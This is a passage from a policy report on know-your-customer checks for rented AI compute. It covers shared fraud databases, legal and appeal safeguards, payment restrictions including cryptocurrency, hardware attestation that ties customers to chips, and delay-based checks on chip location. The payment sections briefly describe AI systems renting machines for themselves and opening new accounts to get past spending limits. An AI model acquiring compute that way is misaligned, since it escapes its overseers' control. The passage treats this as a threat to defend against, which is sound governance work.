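| Section 314(b), United States | Several thousand financial institutions | Questions and answers about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing | Running since 2002 |
| COSMIC, Singapore | Six large banks at launch | Information about customers who show several warning signs | Running since April 2024 |
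| Transactie Monitoring Nederland | Five Dutch banks | Payment data of business customers, with identities replaced by codes | Founded in 2020; its owners began to wind down joint monitoring in 2024 |
| Invidem, Nordic countries | Six banks | Identity files on corporate customers | Founded in 2019; closed after a few years |
| Cifas, United Kingdom | More than 700 organisations | Cases of fraud that meet a standard of proof | Running since 1988 |

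Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 anti-terrorism law, supports a query service in which banks registered with FinCEN may ask each other about a suspicious customer. The law protects them from liability if they follow its conditions, and they may use the answers to decide whether to open or keep an account. Participation is voluntary and a bank can ignore a question, so the number of registered members is a poor measure of how much they share. The protection covers only financial institutions, so compute providers would need a separate law for similar protection.

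COSMIC is the closest model for large compute rentals, because it has few members and focuses on the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. Singapore's financial regulator owns and operates the platform. A bank can ask another bank for information when a customer shows enough warning signs. If the signs are more serious, it can send information unasked, and in the most serious cases it can place an alert that all members see. The law protects banks that share information in good faith and with reasonable care. Before ending a customer relationship, a bank must make its own assessment and should give the customer a chance to explain. COSMIC is still new, and there is little public evidence of how many evaders it has stopped.

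Cifas runs a list of cases shared among its members, who may enter a case only if the evidence is strong enough to report to the police. Most fraud entries stay for up to six years. Members that find a match are supposed to investigate rather than automatically refuse the applicant. Members recorded more than 420,000 cases in 2024 and estimate that the system prevents losses of around £2 billion a year. That estimate depends on what they assume would have happened without the system, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison between members and similar firms outside the scheme.

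The more ambitious Dutch venture combined payments from five banks, so it could follow money through a chain of accounts even when each bank saw only one link. But it analysed the payments of all business customers, including those nobody suspected. The Dutch data protection authority strongly opposed a bill to extend this kind of monitoring, and new EU rules limited sharing mainly to higher-risk customers. Compute providers could face the same objection if they pooled all customers' usage data to look for orders split between providers.

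Invidem tried to give Nordic banks a common identity file for each corporate customer, so that the customer would not have to answer the same questions for each bank. Such a utility has to satisfy every bank's requirements, and each bank remains legally responsible for its own checks. If a bank repeats the work to protect itself, the utility saves little. Singapore abandoned a similar project in 2018 because it would have cost more than expected.

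The three surviving schemes share information only about suspicious customers, while the two that closed, Invidem and the Dutch venture, collected information about all customers. Five schemes are too few to prove a rule, and the two closed schemes failed for different reasons. For compute rental, the pattern still favours a query service combined with a short list of well-documented cases.

### Legal obstacles and replies

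European data protection law covers people, not companies, so recording a company's name and register number causes fewer problems than recording the names of its directors. The law also restricts private registers of criminal offences, and this restriction could apply to entries about suspected export violations. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A shared risk score that led providers to reject individuals automatically could fall under the same ruling. Providers can reduce these legal risks by recording few personal details, deleting them on time and having a person make each decision.

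Competition law is a more serious obstacle in cloud computing than in banking. A handful of companies control most of the market, and an agreement among them to refuse a customer might be an illegal boycott. US competition authorities have said that well-designed sharing of cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, as Egan and Heim point out. Egan and Heim want the authorities to publish similar guidance for compute KYC, or Congress to pass a law that protects it. In a 2006 case about a Spanish credit register, the EU's highest court accepted such registers in principle if the market was not highly concentrated, lenders could not identify each other through the register, and access was open on equal terms. Cloud providers may fail the first condition, which makes the other two more important. Providers should never share information about prices or spare capacity, and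 each should decide for itself whether to accept a customer.

A false entry can also be defamatory. In 2017 the news and data company Thomson Reuters apologised to Finsbury Park Mosque in London and paid it £10,000 because its World-Check database, which banks around the world use to screen customers, had wrongly linked the mosque to terrorism. The law in many countries gives some protection to honest warnings between people with a legitimate interest in the subject, but usually not to malicious ones. A legal safe harbour could extend this protection to compute providers that keep evidence and act in good faith. The safe harbour should not cover a provider that lists a customer in the database as punishment for moving to a competitor.

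Customers' contracts also promise confidentiality. Kelly and Saade recommend terms of service that let providers share account information with each other when needed to prevent abuse. This works for new contracts, though a large customer may negotiate to have the clause removed. An independent database operator can prevent a provider that queries the database from seeing which other providers serve the customer.

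A safe harbour against one kind of claim may leave providers exposed to others. A 2023 British law, for example, protects banks from claims for breach of confidentiality when they share certain information to fight economic crime, but they must still comply with data protection law. Providers that operate in many countries would need protection in each, or would have to share only what the strictest country allows.

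### Wrong entries and appeals

A secret list can do great damage to the people on it, even if the companies that use it consider it useful. A British organisation called the Consulting Association kept files on more than 3,000 construction workers, many of whom had been active in trade unions or raised safety concerns. Building companies paid to check applicants against the files. The workers could not correct entries they did not know about, and some struggled for years to find work. The data protection regulator seized the files in 2009, and the companies later paid tens of millions of pounds to settle claims.

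Compute providers could make similar mistakes if they recorded vague impressions such as "links to China". An entry should describe what the customer did, for instance that it submitted a forged register extract. The provider should keep the extract. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, criminals also trade stolen logins for cloud accounts, many of which are dormant. If a thief uses such an account, an entry under the account holder's name would punish the victim. The database should instead record the thief's payment card and network address, and mark the account holder as a victim. The 2024 proposal would have made providers plan for customers who wrongly fail a check and for people whose details someone else has used.

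Customers can only appeal an entry they know about. When a shared database contributes to a refusal, the provider should therefore tell the customer so, and say who runs the database and what type of suspicion it records. The customer could then ask the provider that made the entry to review it. If they still disagree, an independent reviewer could decide. During the review, other providers should see that the customer disputes the entry.

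US credit-reporting law generally gives an agency 30 days to investigate a disputed entry. That may be too long for a compute customer. A company waiting to rent 2,000 chips would lose 1.4 million chip-hours in that time, and perhaps its place in the queue. The database operator could set a limit of five working days for large orders and suspend an entry if the provider that filed it has not defended it by then. An evader could exploit the deadline by appealing every entry, but a provider with good evidence should be able to respond quickly.

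A correction must also reach every provider that has read the false entry. The database operator needs a log of every match so that it can notify those providers and ask them to reconsider their decisions. When two providers compare records using private set intersection, there is no central log, so they must keep their own.

Evidence can also become outdated, since a nominee director may leave a front company or an honest buyer may take it over. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep identity records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account, which is a reasonable starting point for shared entries. A provider that wants to keep an entry longer should have to show new evidence. Cifas's limit of up to six years seems long when chips and companies change so quickly, though a shorter limit makes it easier for an evader to wait and return under its old name.

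An explanation could sometimes warn an evader that the authorities are investigating. The provider may then have to withhold details, but a reviewer with access to the evidence can still test it. Without such a review, any provider could avoid an appeal by claiming that the matter was secret.

### Set-up and running costs

No budget for a database shared among compute providers seems to be public. Egan and Heim report that the 2024 US federal budget allocated $229 million to FinCEN, including money for 350 staff. A shared compute database should cost far less, because FinCEN supervises a much larger industry.

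A small independent operator of the database might need 12 people to examine evidence, handle appeals and maintain the software. At an assumed $200,000 each per year, they would cost $2.4 million annually, or $120,000 for each of 20 members, before legal fees and security. A large provider could easily afford that, but a small reseller might not be able to. Basing fees on chip-hours sold would let small providers join cheaply, leaving evaders with fewer providers outside the system.

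## Limits on anonymous and cryptocurrency payment

Shared databases and account matching use payment details, but a card or wallet number identifies a person only if someone has checked who holds it. If a provider accepts payment only from accounts whose holders a bank has checked, an evader has to get past the bank's checks as well as the provider's.

### What a payment reveals

A bank transfer usually shows the provider the name on the paying account, but with a company card the provider may see only the name the customer typed in. If the card is stolen, the real cardholder will probably dispute the charge, so the provider learns of the false identity a few weeks later.

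Prepaid cards, vouchers and gift codes may be impossible to trace to a buyer, because they can often be bought with cash in a shop. Since 2020, EU rules have required card issuers to identify the holder of a prepaid card for online payments above €50. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, €50 buys fewer than 20 chip-hours.

A cryptocurrency payment comes from a wallet, which is software that holds a secret key to the coins at an address. For most cryptocurrencies, a public ledger shows every transfer between addresses but no names. If the coins came from an exchange, a business that trades them for ordinary money, investigators can ask the exchange who withdrew them. Coins are much harder to trace if they went through a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to hide their origin. Some cryptocurrencies, such as Monero, conceal the transfers themselves.

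### Five restrictions

A provider can accept any payment method up to a spending limit and require a bank-verified one above it. The limit has to apply to a customer's total spending. Renting 2,000 chips at $3 each per hour costs $6,000 an hour, so if the limit were $10,000 per payment, a customer could keep them running by paying every 100 minutes. At this price, 10²⁶ operations cost about $208 million, so if the limit were $10,000 in total, an evader would need about 21,000 accounts to buy them.

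Providers could also accept cryptocurrency only through a regulated exchange that has verified the customer. Customers of Runpod, a GPU rental company, must complete any required identity check before their first crypto payment, according to Runpod's *Billing overview*. If a customer's bank declines their card, Runpod recommends opening an account at the exchange Crypto.com and completing its checks in advance. This helps honest customers with an overcautious bank, but a declined card can also be a sign of fraud, so the provider should find out why the bank refused it.

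The web-hosting company ServerAstra accepts cryptocurrency directly and converts it afterwards at a regulated exchange. The exchange may ask where the coins came from, so ServerAstra may ask the customer for a name, a country, the purpose of the payment and, where feasible, the wallet address. If the customer doesn't answer, ServerAstra may return the money or restrict the service, according to its *Customer Verification & Crypto Payment Information Policy (KYC, Fraud, Travel Rule)* (2026). The answers are only the customer's statements unless ServerAstra also asks for documents. A provider that keeps the coins or spends them without converting them avoids the exchange's questions.

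A provider can also ask for proof that the customer controls the paying wallet. The provider sends a random message, the customer signs it with the wallet's secret key, and the provider checks the signature against the public address. This takes seconds and stops customers from claiming somebody else's wallet with a clean history, but it does not show who the customer is. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, checks US bank accounts in a similar way, by making two small deposits and requiring the customer to report the amounts.

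Matching the payer's name to the account holder's makes it harder to use a stolen card or have a stranger pay the bill. Honest customers will often fail this test, for example when a parent company pays for a subsidiary or a university finance office pays for a laboratory. The provider can let them register the other payer in advance and explain the connection. Cloudfanatic, a small hosting company, has a simpler rule. It accepts Bitcoin only from customers who have already paid once by another method, such as a card or PayPal. A customer could meet this requirement by making one small payment with a borrowed card.

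Finally, a provider can limit what customers get before they pay. Akamai requires a valid payment method to confirm the identity of trial customers and excludes GPUs from its free credit. The computing marketplace Akash asks trial customers only for an email address or an existing Google or GitHub login. It gives them $1 of credit, stops each job after 24 hours and withholds data-centre chips such as the H100 until they add a payment method, according to Akash Network's *Quick Start*.

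### What GPU rental companies accept

Some GPU rental companies own their chips, while peer-to-peer marketplaces rent out chips from many independent owners. Akash Network's *What is Akash* advertises renting with a customer's own crypto wallet as "No KYC, permissionless". Customers who pay by card go through a check.

Vast.ai, another marketplace, says customers can start with $5 and be running jobs within five minutes. It markets itself to AI agents that buy their own computing power, and its *Agent-Ready AI Infrastructure* ends with "No humans required." Chip suppliers face a stricter check, perhaps because Vast.ai has to pay them. They must verify their identity before they can list a machine, according to Vast.ai's *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of GPU clouds, found that Vast.ai generally tells customers only the country where a supplier's machine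 is located.

SaladCloud customers can buy credit with cards or several cryptocurrencies, including stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. The company asks customers who pay in cryptocurrency for a billing address, but only to calculate tax.

| Company | Payment accepted | What a crypto customer provides | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runpod | Cards, including prepaid cards; crypto; invoices above $5,000 | Any identity check required | $80 an hour by default, rising with account history |
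| Vast.ai | Cards; crypto through payment companies | A verified email address; the payment company may ask for more | $5 to start |
| Akash Network, wallet route | Crypto | No identity check | No time limit on jobs |
| SaladCloud | Cards; crypto | Billing address and a compatible wallet | $10,000 per online purchase; larger ones through staff |
| DigitalOcean | Cards, except prepaid and virtual ones; PayPal and similar services; bank debit; stablecoins | Name and address | Crypto open only to some customers |

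These are published terms, and a company may check more in practice. Runpod's default limit is the most useful for compute KYC, although its stated purpose is to protect customers from unexpected bills. At $3 per chip-hour, an account limited to $80 an hour can rent about 27 chips. An evader would need nearly 300 such accounts running all year to reach 10²⁶ operations.

Some companies have a reason to encourage crypto payment. The marketplace io.net gives customers a 5–10% discount for paying with its own token, according to its *What payment methods does io.net accept?* In November 2024, Vultr, a larger cloud company, listed crypto and gift codes among its payment methods.

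### Marketplaces and frontier training

Vast.ai advertises more than 20,000 GPUs. They include more than 68 types and are spread over more than 40 data centres, and some are rented to other customers. Even if all of them were as fast as an H100 and worked on one training run at 40% utilisation, they would take about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Vast.ai also offers purpose-built training clusters, but SemiAnalysis found that customers have to request them individually.

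Akash Network reports more than 1,000 GPUs, with average utilisation of 60% in 2025. Even if all of them were available, a thousand H100s would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Akash's suppliers are spread over more than 85 countries, so a Chinese company renting through Akash would be unlikely to exceed the remote-access rule's threshold of 758 H100s at any one data centre.

Slow connections between sites are another obstacle. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) looked at projects that pool chips over the internet to train a model. The largest of these projects' training runs used about a thousandth of the computing used for the leading models of the time. The largest active network performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, about 1/300 of the rate of a frontier data centre. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take three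 and a half years.

Training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year and frontier training about fivefold, so at those rates internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect this before 2030, because the networks would struggle to attract enough chips. It considers the technical problems more manageable, since methods that exchange updates less often already work for smaller models.

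For now, anonymous payment at marketplaces matters more for smaller projects, such as hacking from rented servers, training biological models that need little computing, and AI systems renting machines for themselves. An AI system can control a crypto wallet without a bank account, so a payment rule could stop it even if it had gotten past a sign-up form.

### Rules on crypto payments

In 2019, FATF extended a rule for bank transfers to cryptocurrency. Under this "travel rule", an exchange that sends coins for a customer must pass the sender's and recipient's names to the exchange that receives them. FATF lets countries require less information below $1,000. The EU has applied its version to transfers of any size since December 2024. For transfers above €1,000 to or from a privately held wallet, the exchange must also assess whether its customer controls the wallet.

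The travel rule applies to crypto businesses, and a company that rents out chips normally isn't one. If a customer pays a provider directly from a private wallet, no exchange has to pass on any names. The rule can still affect the customer later, when the provider converts the coins, as ServerAstra's policy shows.

From July 2027, EU law will ban banks and crypto businesses from keeping anonymous crypto accounts or accounts that hide transactions, including through privacy coins. It will not ban people from holding coins in private wallets or paying a cloud company from them. Someone evading customer checks could therefore still pay anonymously, but would find it harder to get coins from an EU exchange without identification.

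In the United States, FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a joint proposal with four other financial regulators, would require stablecoin issuers to run identity checks on their customers. But stablecoins can change hands many times after the issuer sells them, so the person who finally uses them to rent chips may never have dealt with the issuer.

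The Commerce Department (2024) proposed that cloud providers record every customer's "means and source of payment", and its definition of cloud services included free trials. Reports to the government about large training runs would have included the same payment details, according to DWT. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* notes that the identification rules for banks do not require this information.

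The proposal would have required providers to verify only foreign customers, so an evader could have avoided verification by posing as an American. A payment from a foreign bank might have exposed the lie, but the data-collection duty did not itself prohibit anonymous payment. A provider could apparently have met that duty by recording a Bitcoin address.

There is little evidence that such rules reduce illicit use. FATF reported that by mid-2025, 99 jurisdictions had passed or were passing travel-rule laws, and that criminals were using stablecoins more. This does not show that the rules failed, because crime might have grown faster without them and many countries barely enforced them. Use of the mixer Tornado Cash dropped sharply after the US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, but later partly recovered. The software had no central operator that could shut it down, and Akash describes its own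 network in similar terms. No public study appears to measure how payment limits affect evasion in compute rental.

### Who gets through and who loses access

A front company with a business bank account can satisfy all five restrictions. The bank may have relied on the company's own statement of who owns it, so a payment from that account adds little evidence about who controls the company. An evader can also pay a reseller in cryptocurrency and have the reseller pay the data centre by bank transfer, unless the data centre's contract requires the reseller to apply the same payment limits to its own customers.

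The restrictions work better against people who open many small accounts. Each account needs a verified source of payment, and if the evader uses the same one for several, the provider can link the accounts. The restrictions also stop some users of false identities, who may have a forged passport but no bank account in the same name.

Limits on these payments would also shut out some honest customers. The World Bank estimates that 1.3 billion adults had no bank or mobile-money account in 2024. Few of them want to rent AI chips, but even customers with bank accounts can have trouble paying. DigitalOcean warns that customers in India must enable their cards for international payments, and that cards from some Indian banks are more likely to be declined than others. It also refuses cards issued in countries under US sanctions. A dissident in such a country may be able to pay only with cryptocurrency,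 and a bank record of the payment could be dangerous if the government can read it. Other customers don't want their bank to know what they rent.

A low spending limit would spare many of these people. With a total limit of $500, a student could still use eight chips for 20 hours, while an evader would need more than 400,000 accounts to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit would do less to stop an AI system that needed only one eight-chip machine, because the system could open a new account every 20 hours. A provider worried about this would need a live-presence check even for small customers.

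The checks themselves should cost merchants little. Vast.ai claims more than 120,000 customers. If 5% of them paid in cryptocurrency and an automated identity check cost $2, checking those customers would cost about $12,000, plus staff time for cases the software could not settle. Lost sales would probably cost more, especially for a marketplace that attracts customers by not asking who they are. Merchants would also lose a protection against fraud. SaladCloud's crypto payments are final, whereas a cardholder can dispute a charge after the chips have done the work and leave the provider with the loss.

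## Tying a verified customer to specific chips by hardware attestation

A provider can identify a customer correctly, accept only traceable payment and still lie about which chips the customer uses. In the earlier example, a Spanish data centre had to tell its server maker how many of its 1,000 B300 chips went to restricted companies, but nothing stopped it from entering a false number in a spreadsheet.

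Remote attestation lets a regulator or chip seller check part of a provider's account of which customers rent which chips. Each chip issues a signed statement of its identity and the software it runs, which can be checked from a distance. The provider can link that identity to a verified customer in a signed record. An outsider can then check that the chips are real, that none appears in two rentals at once, and that the customer has agreed to the entry.

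Chip makers already offer hardware attestation. The customer side would use existing techniques, but no provider appears to have combined the two for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on rented computing power.

### How a chip proves its identity

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the internet standard for attestation distinguishes three roles. The attester is the chip, the verifier checks the chip's evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. For know-your-customer (KYC) checks on computing power, the relying party would be the regulator or chip seller.

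Nvidia publishes few details of its system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on the H100 from patents, driver code and intercepted messages:

1. At manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into the chip, where only a security processor can use it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
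2. When the chip starts, it mixes the secret with measurements of its firmware (its built-in software) to make a second key. The first key signs a certificate for the second.
3. The verifier collects five certificates, which lead from the second key to Nvidia's own root certificate, and checks the signatures. It uses its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the one on the machine.
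4. The verifier asks Nvidia's servers whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, for instance because a key has leaked.
5. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, called the challenge. The chip replies with a report of its firmware and settings, signed with the second key.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the report with reference values from Nvidia.

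The random number stops anyone from replaying an old reply. In a toy example, the chip's secret number is 7. It signs a challenge by raising it to the seventh power and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The verifier cubes the reply, again keeps the remainder, and should get the challenge back:

today's challenge: 4; correct reply: 16; verifier's result: 4

yesterday's challenge: 5; correct reply: 14; verifier's result: 5

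If someone replays yesterday's 14 today, the verifier gets 5 instead of 4 and rejects it. Real systems use far larger numbers.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields a verifier receives after attestation. They include the chip's model and unique identity, its firmware version, the status of its certificates, and whether the random number matched, but no field identifies the customer.

### Adding the customer

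The provider has to supply the missing information in a rental record. This would contain the customer's register number and ultimate parent, the public half of its hardware login key, the identity of each chip, and the start and end times. To tie the record to the chips, the provider can hash it together with the verifier's random number and use the result as the challenge:

challenge = hash(random number + rental record)

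Each chip signs this challenge, so the provider can't later attach the same replies to a different record. The replies show that someone who controlled the chips presented this record at this time, but that could have been the provider acting alone. The customer should therefore log in, challenge the chips itself, and use its login key to sign the list of chip identities it finds.

Confidential computing, which runs the customer's work in a virtual machine whose memory the provider cannot read, can strengthen the link between customer and chips. On the H100, it needs a central processor with similar protection. That processor produces its own attestation report, which covers the software the virtual machine started with. If that software admits only the holder of the customer's login key, this report and the H100's together connect the key to the chips. A customer with administrator rights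 could still let someone else in later.

Two designs offer partial precedents. Nvidia describes a system that releases the decryption key for an AI model only after the hardware passes attestation. A provider could similarly withhold access until the rental record is complete. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes a proposal by Bodea and colleagues for AI agents that share a sealed virtual machine. The proposal combines the identities and software measurements of everyone involved into one attested identity.

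The provider then adds the signed record to a log in which each entry depends on the one before:

code of entry *n* = hash(entry *n* + code of entry *n* − 1)

If the provider changes a log entry, the codes of that entry and all later entries change. A regulator that saved the last code before the change will notice when it checks the log again. The provider could show the regulator one log and the chip seller another, so the regulator and the seller also need to compare codes.

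Records that expire quickly give the provider regular occasions to re-check the customer. If every record lasted 30 days, the patient buyer of Alvor Imaging, who stayed at 200 chips, would need a new one within a month of the sale. If each record also included the date of the last ownership check, an auditor could see whether the provider had asked about ownership again.

### One rental through the protocol

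The Spanish data centre rents 40 B300s, in five servers of eight chips each, to the Spanish subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker for March.

1. When the server maker ships the 1,000 chips, it gives BIS a list of their identities.
2. In February the data centre checks the subsidiary, identifies its Chinese parent and registers its login key.
3. On 1 March the data centre writes the rental record, gets a random number from an independent verifier and collects 40 signed replies.
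4. The subsidiary logs in, finds the same 40 chips and signs the list.
5. The data centre signs the record and adds it to the log. The verifier challenges the chips again every day.
6. On 31 March the data centre logs the end of the rental and marks the chips as idle.

| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Its chips are genuine and run approved firmware | Whether the subsidiary lets others use them |
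| Subsidiary | It has 40 genuine B300s | Who rents the other 960 |
| Server maker | This rental adds 2,160,000 TPP to the restricted companies' total | What the chips compute |
| Nvidia | The chips' identities and the network addresses that the checks come from | The subsidiary's name, unless someone sends it |
| BIS, on request | The full record and the signed replies | Who is behind the subsidiary's login |

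### Which lies become harder

Suppose the data centre secretly sells 150 of its chips and lists them as rented to a European customer. If the new owner takes the chips offline, they can't answer the daily challenge. Some chips will fail to answer because they are broken, so the verifier also needs repair records to tell the difference. But attestation works over any distance, so a chip that has left Spain can still answer if its new owner cooperates. To catch this, the verifier has to check the chip's location separately, for example by measuring how long its replies take.

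BIS can find undeclared chips by comparing the log with the server maker's shipping list, since each chip on the list should appear in the log as rented, idle or under repair. Smuggled and second-hand chips would not be on the list, and attestation cannot find a chip that nobody challenges. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide chip registry that would help, combined with a record of each chip's successive owners, KYC for users and location checks after sale. The proposal has a much more ambitious aim, which is to enable governments to halt large training runs altogether.

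Double-booked capacity is easier to find, because software can reject any record whose chips are already assigned to another rental at the same time. This protects honest customers from a provider that sells the same chips twice. A provider that wants to hide a Chinese customer would leave that customer out of the log and record the chips under another name. To do this, it would need a second company that had passed the identity check and was willing to sign for chips it did not use, whereas before it only had to report a false number.

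A front company is that kind of accomplice. It can pass the check, sign for its chips and run someone else's training job on them, and every signature will be valid. A customer can also give its login key to another company, or accept outside jobs through its own service. The Irish reseller in the earlier example could add records for its own customers, and the log could be used to confirm that it had not assigned more than its 400 chips. But the accuracy of those customers' names would still depend on the reseller's checks. Attestation is therefore much better evidence of a provider's stock of chips than of who benefits from them.

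### What current chips support

Nvidia supports confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. On Blackwell servers it covers up to eight connected chips, and on the Vera Rubin NVL72 it covers a rack of 72. A training cluster of thousands of chips would need many separate attestations in one rental record. A talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) described it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

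Super Protocol (2026), a company in this field, reports that Nvidia extended its support on 21 October to existing racks that combine Blackwell chips with Nvidia's Grace processors. These racks use a "bare metal" version, in which the customer must build and secure the whole software stack itself. That may suit a large AI developer, but few smaller customers could manage it.

Some rental companies already offer the technology. Google Cloud documents sealed virtual machines with H100s, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Spheron, a GPU rental company, provides confidential mode only to customers who reserve capacity, not to those who rent on demand. That restriction leaves out small online accounts, but confidential mode could still cover the large rentals that matter most for compute KYC.

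Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence service is the closest thing to an automatic chip inventory. The owner installs a small open-source program on each machine, and the service checks the chips' integrity daily or on demand. Owners can download the results as a report. The attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, although the H100 can attest itself through Nvidia's other tools. The owner also decides which machines to enrol, so a regulator would have to compare the report with a shipping list.

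Nvidia designed this service for maintenance. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, it said the service was optional and that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Buyers who accepted the software on those terms might object if BIS made it a condition of supply.

### How far regulators could rely on it

Confidential computing was designed to protect a customer from a dishonest provider, but regulators would use it for compute KYC, where the provider and customer may be working together to deceive a third party. Attackers with physical access to machines have defeated some attestation schemes, and Nvidia's design is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

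A regulator that relied on attestation would also be trusting a system that outsiders can examine only in part. Gu and colleagues could not fully assess one data path because Nvidia's software for it is closed. They also found that some information about commands between the processor and the GPU travels unencrypted, which could let the machine's operator follow certain activity.

Attesting what a chip is computing is harder than identifying the chip, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that such attestation still needs research and development before governments can depend on it. In 2024, Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing would eventually let customers prove what their chips are computing without revealing their data.

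Other researchers are trying to recognise chips without a stored key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, re-identified individual chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes recognising chips by differences in memory timing, which an ordinary customer can measure without special hardware. Such fingerprints could provide a second check on the key, or identify chips that have no attestation.

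However, small tests are weak evidence about large fleets. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 499,500 possible pairs. If the chance that two chips look alike were 1 in 100,000, about five pairs would be indistinguishable.

### Performance, engineering and privacy

Measurements of how much confidential computing slows a chip differ widely. All of these are for running finished models, not training them:

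| Source | Chip | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* | B300 | 1–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | B200 | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
| *The Serialized Bridge* | B300 | About 26% |
| *The Serialized Bridge* | RTX Pro 6000 | About 10% |

The lowest figures for performance loss come from companies with an interest in the technology, such as Confidential.ai, for which Asad and Grunseid (2026) wrote *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. But independent and commercial tests agree that the chip's own calculations barely slow down. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) traces the loss to the protected connection between the virtual machine and the GPU. Transfers that normally overlap there must run one at a time, so a faster chip spends a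 larger share of its time waiting.

Software therefore makes a large difference to the cost. Renting 2,000 chips for a year at an assumed $3 per chip-hour costs about $53 million. A 2% performance loss would waste $1.1 million, and a 26% loss would waste $13.7 million. The loss in training may differ from both figures, because encrypting the traffic between chips adds its own delay.

According to Nvidia, attestation itself typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to later requests. If a chip can answer a daily identity check outside confidential mode, a provider could keep the inventory without the slowdown, but it would lose the stronger link to the customer's virtual machine.

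Attestation also takes engineering work. For one common setup, Nvidia requires every GPU in a server to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same virtual machine, so customers cannot share the server. According to Nvidia's operations guide, some functions of its programming software do not work in confidential mode. The provider would have to build the log, register login keys and update the records whenever it replaced a broken chip.

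Older chips are a longer-lasting gap. The A100, which preceded the H100, is not on Nvidia's list of supported platforms, and a new rule would not add a protected key to chips already installed. A regulator could accept ordinary inspections for these chips until they go out of use, but that would give evaders a reason to prefer them.

The scheme also depends on the chip maker's servers. Intel offers an attestation service that passes Nvidia's evidence to Nvidia for checking and issues no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable. A rule would need a grace period, or one outage could make every chip in a data centre appear not to exist. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using a device whose certificate has been revoked and obtain a replacement. If Nvidia revoked a certificate by mistake, following that advice could interrupt an innocent customer's training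 run.

Nvidia would also learn more about its buyers. According to its privacy notice, its attestation service collects network addresses and chip identities, and its sales staff decide who gets the next chips. A verifier run by someone else could relay the checks so that Nvidia saw the verifier's address instead of the buyer's.

The rental log is even more sensitive, because it shows which companies rent how many chips and for how long. The provider can give the regulator the full records, give the chip seller only totals, and publish only the hashes. It should add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, so that competitors can't find customers' names by guessing.

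Confidential mode can also hide information that a regulator wants. On the H100, Nvidia disables the chip's performance counters in this mode so that nobody can use them to spy on the customer's work. The provider keeps its billing and network data but loses the counter readings, which might have helped it recognise a large training run.

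## Checking where chips are located

A signed reply shows which chip answered a challenge, but not where the chip was. If the 150 chips that the Spanish data centre secretly sold were online in Shenzhen, the timing of their replies would show that they were no longer in Spain. Shenzhen is more than 10,000 km from Madrid, and a signal through optical fibre takes at least a tenth of a second to travel there and back.

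### How a delay limits distance

A delay-based check uses a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known address. The server starts a clock when it sends the chip a challenge and stops it when the signed reply arrives. Light travels about 200 km through fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

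A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

The chip is usually much closer than that. Cables take detours, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the calculated distance. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites earlier research that found about 5 milliseconds of extra delay at the edge of the network, which could add 500 km. The verifier can reduce this error by repeating the challenge and using the fastest reply.

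Extra delay can only enlarge the circle, so the chip's true position stays inside it. But a slow reply tells the verifier very little, as two cases in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* illustrate. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank. It used published network timings for a landmark server in Osaka:

data centre in Tokyo: 4.665 milliseconds one way × 200 km = 933 km

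data centre in Shanghai: 24.24 milliseconds one way × 200 km = 4,848 km

The first circle excludes China. The second includes Shanghai but also all of Japan, so the slow reply means only that the owner has not shown the chip to be outside China, and that someone should investigate.

It is therefore easier to show that a chip is near a server than that it is outside a given country, which requires the whole circle to lie outside that country. For a server in Spain, a reply within 50 milliseconds would be enough to rule out China. The time limit is much tighter near a border. China is about 350 km from Seoul at its nearest point, so a server in Seoul needs a reply within about 3.5 milliseconds. Gdansk in Poland is less than 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a server there needs a reply in less than 1 millisecond to rule out Russia. A slow router could make an honest data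 centre in Gdansk miss that limit.

### Narrowing the area with several servers

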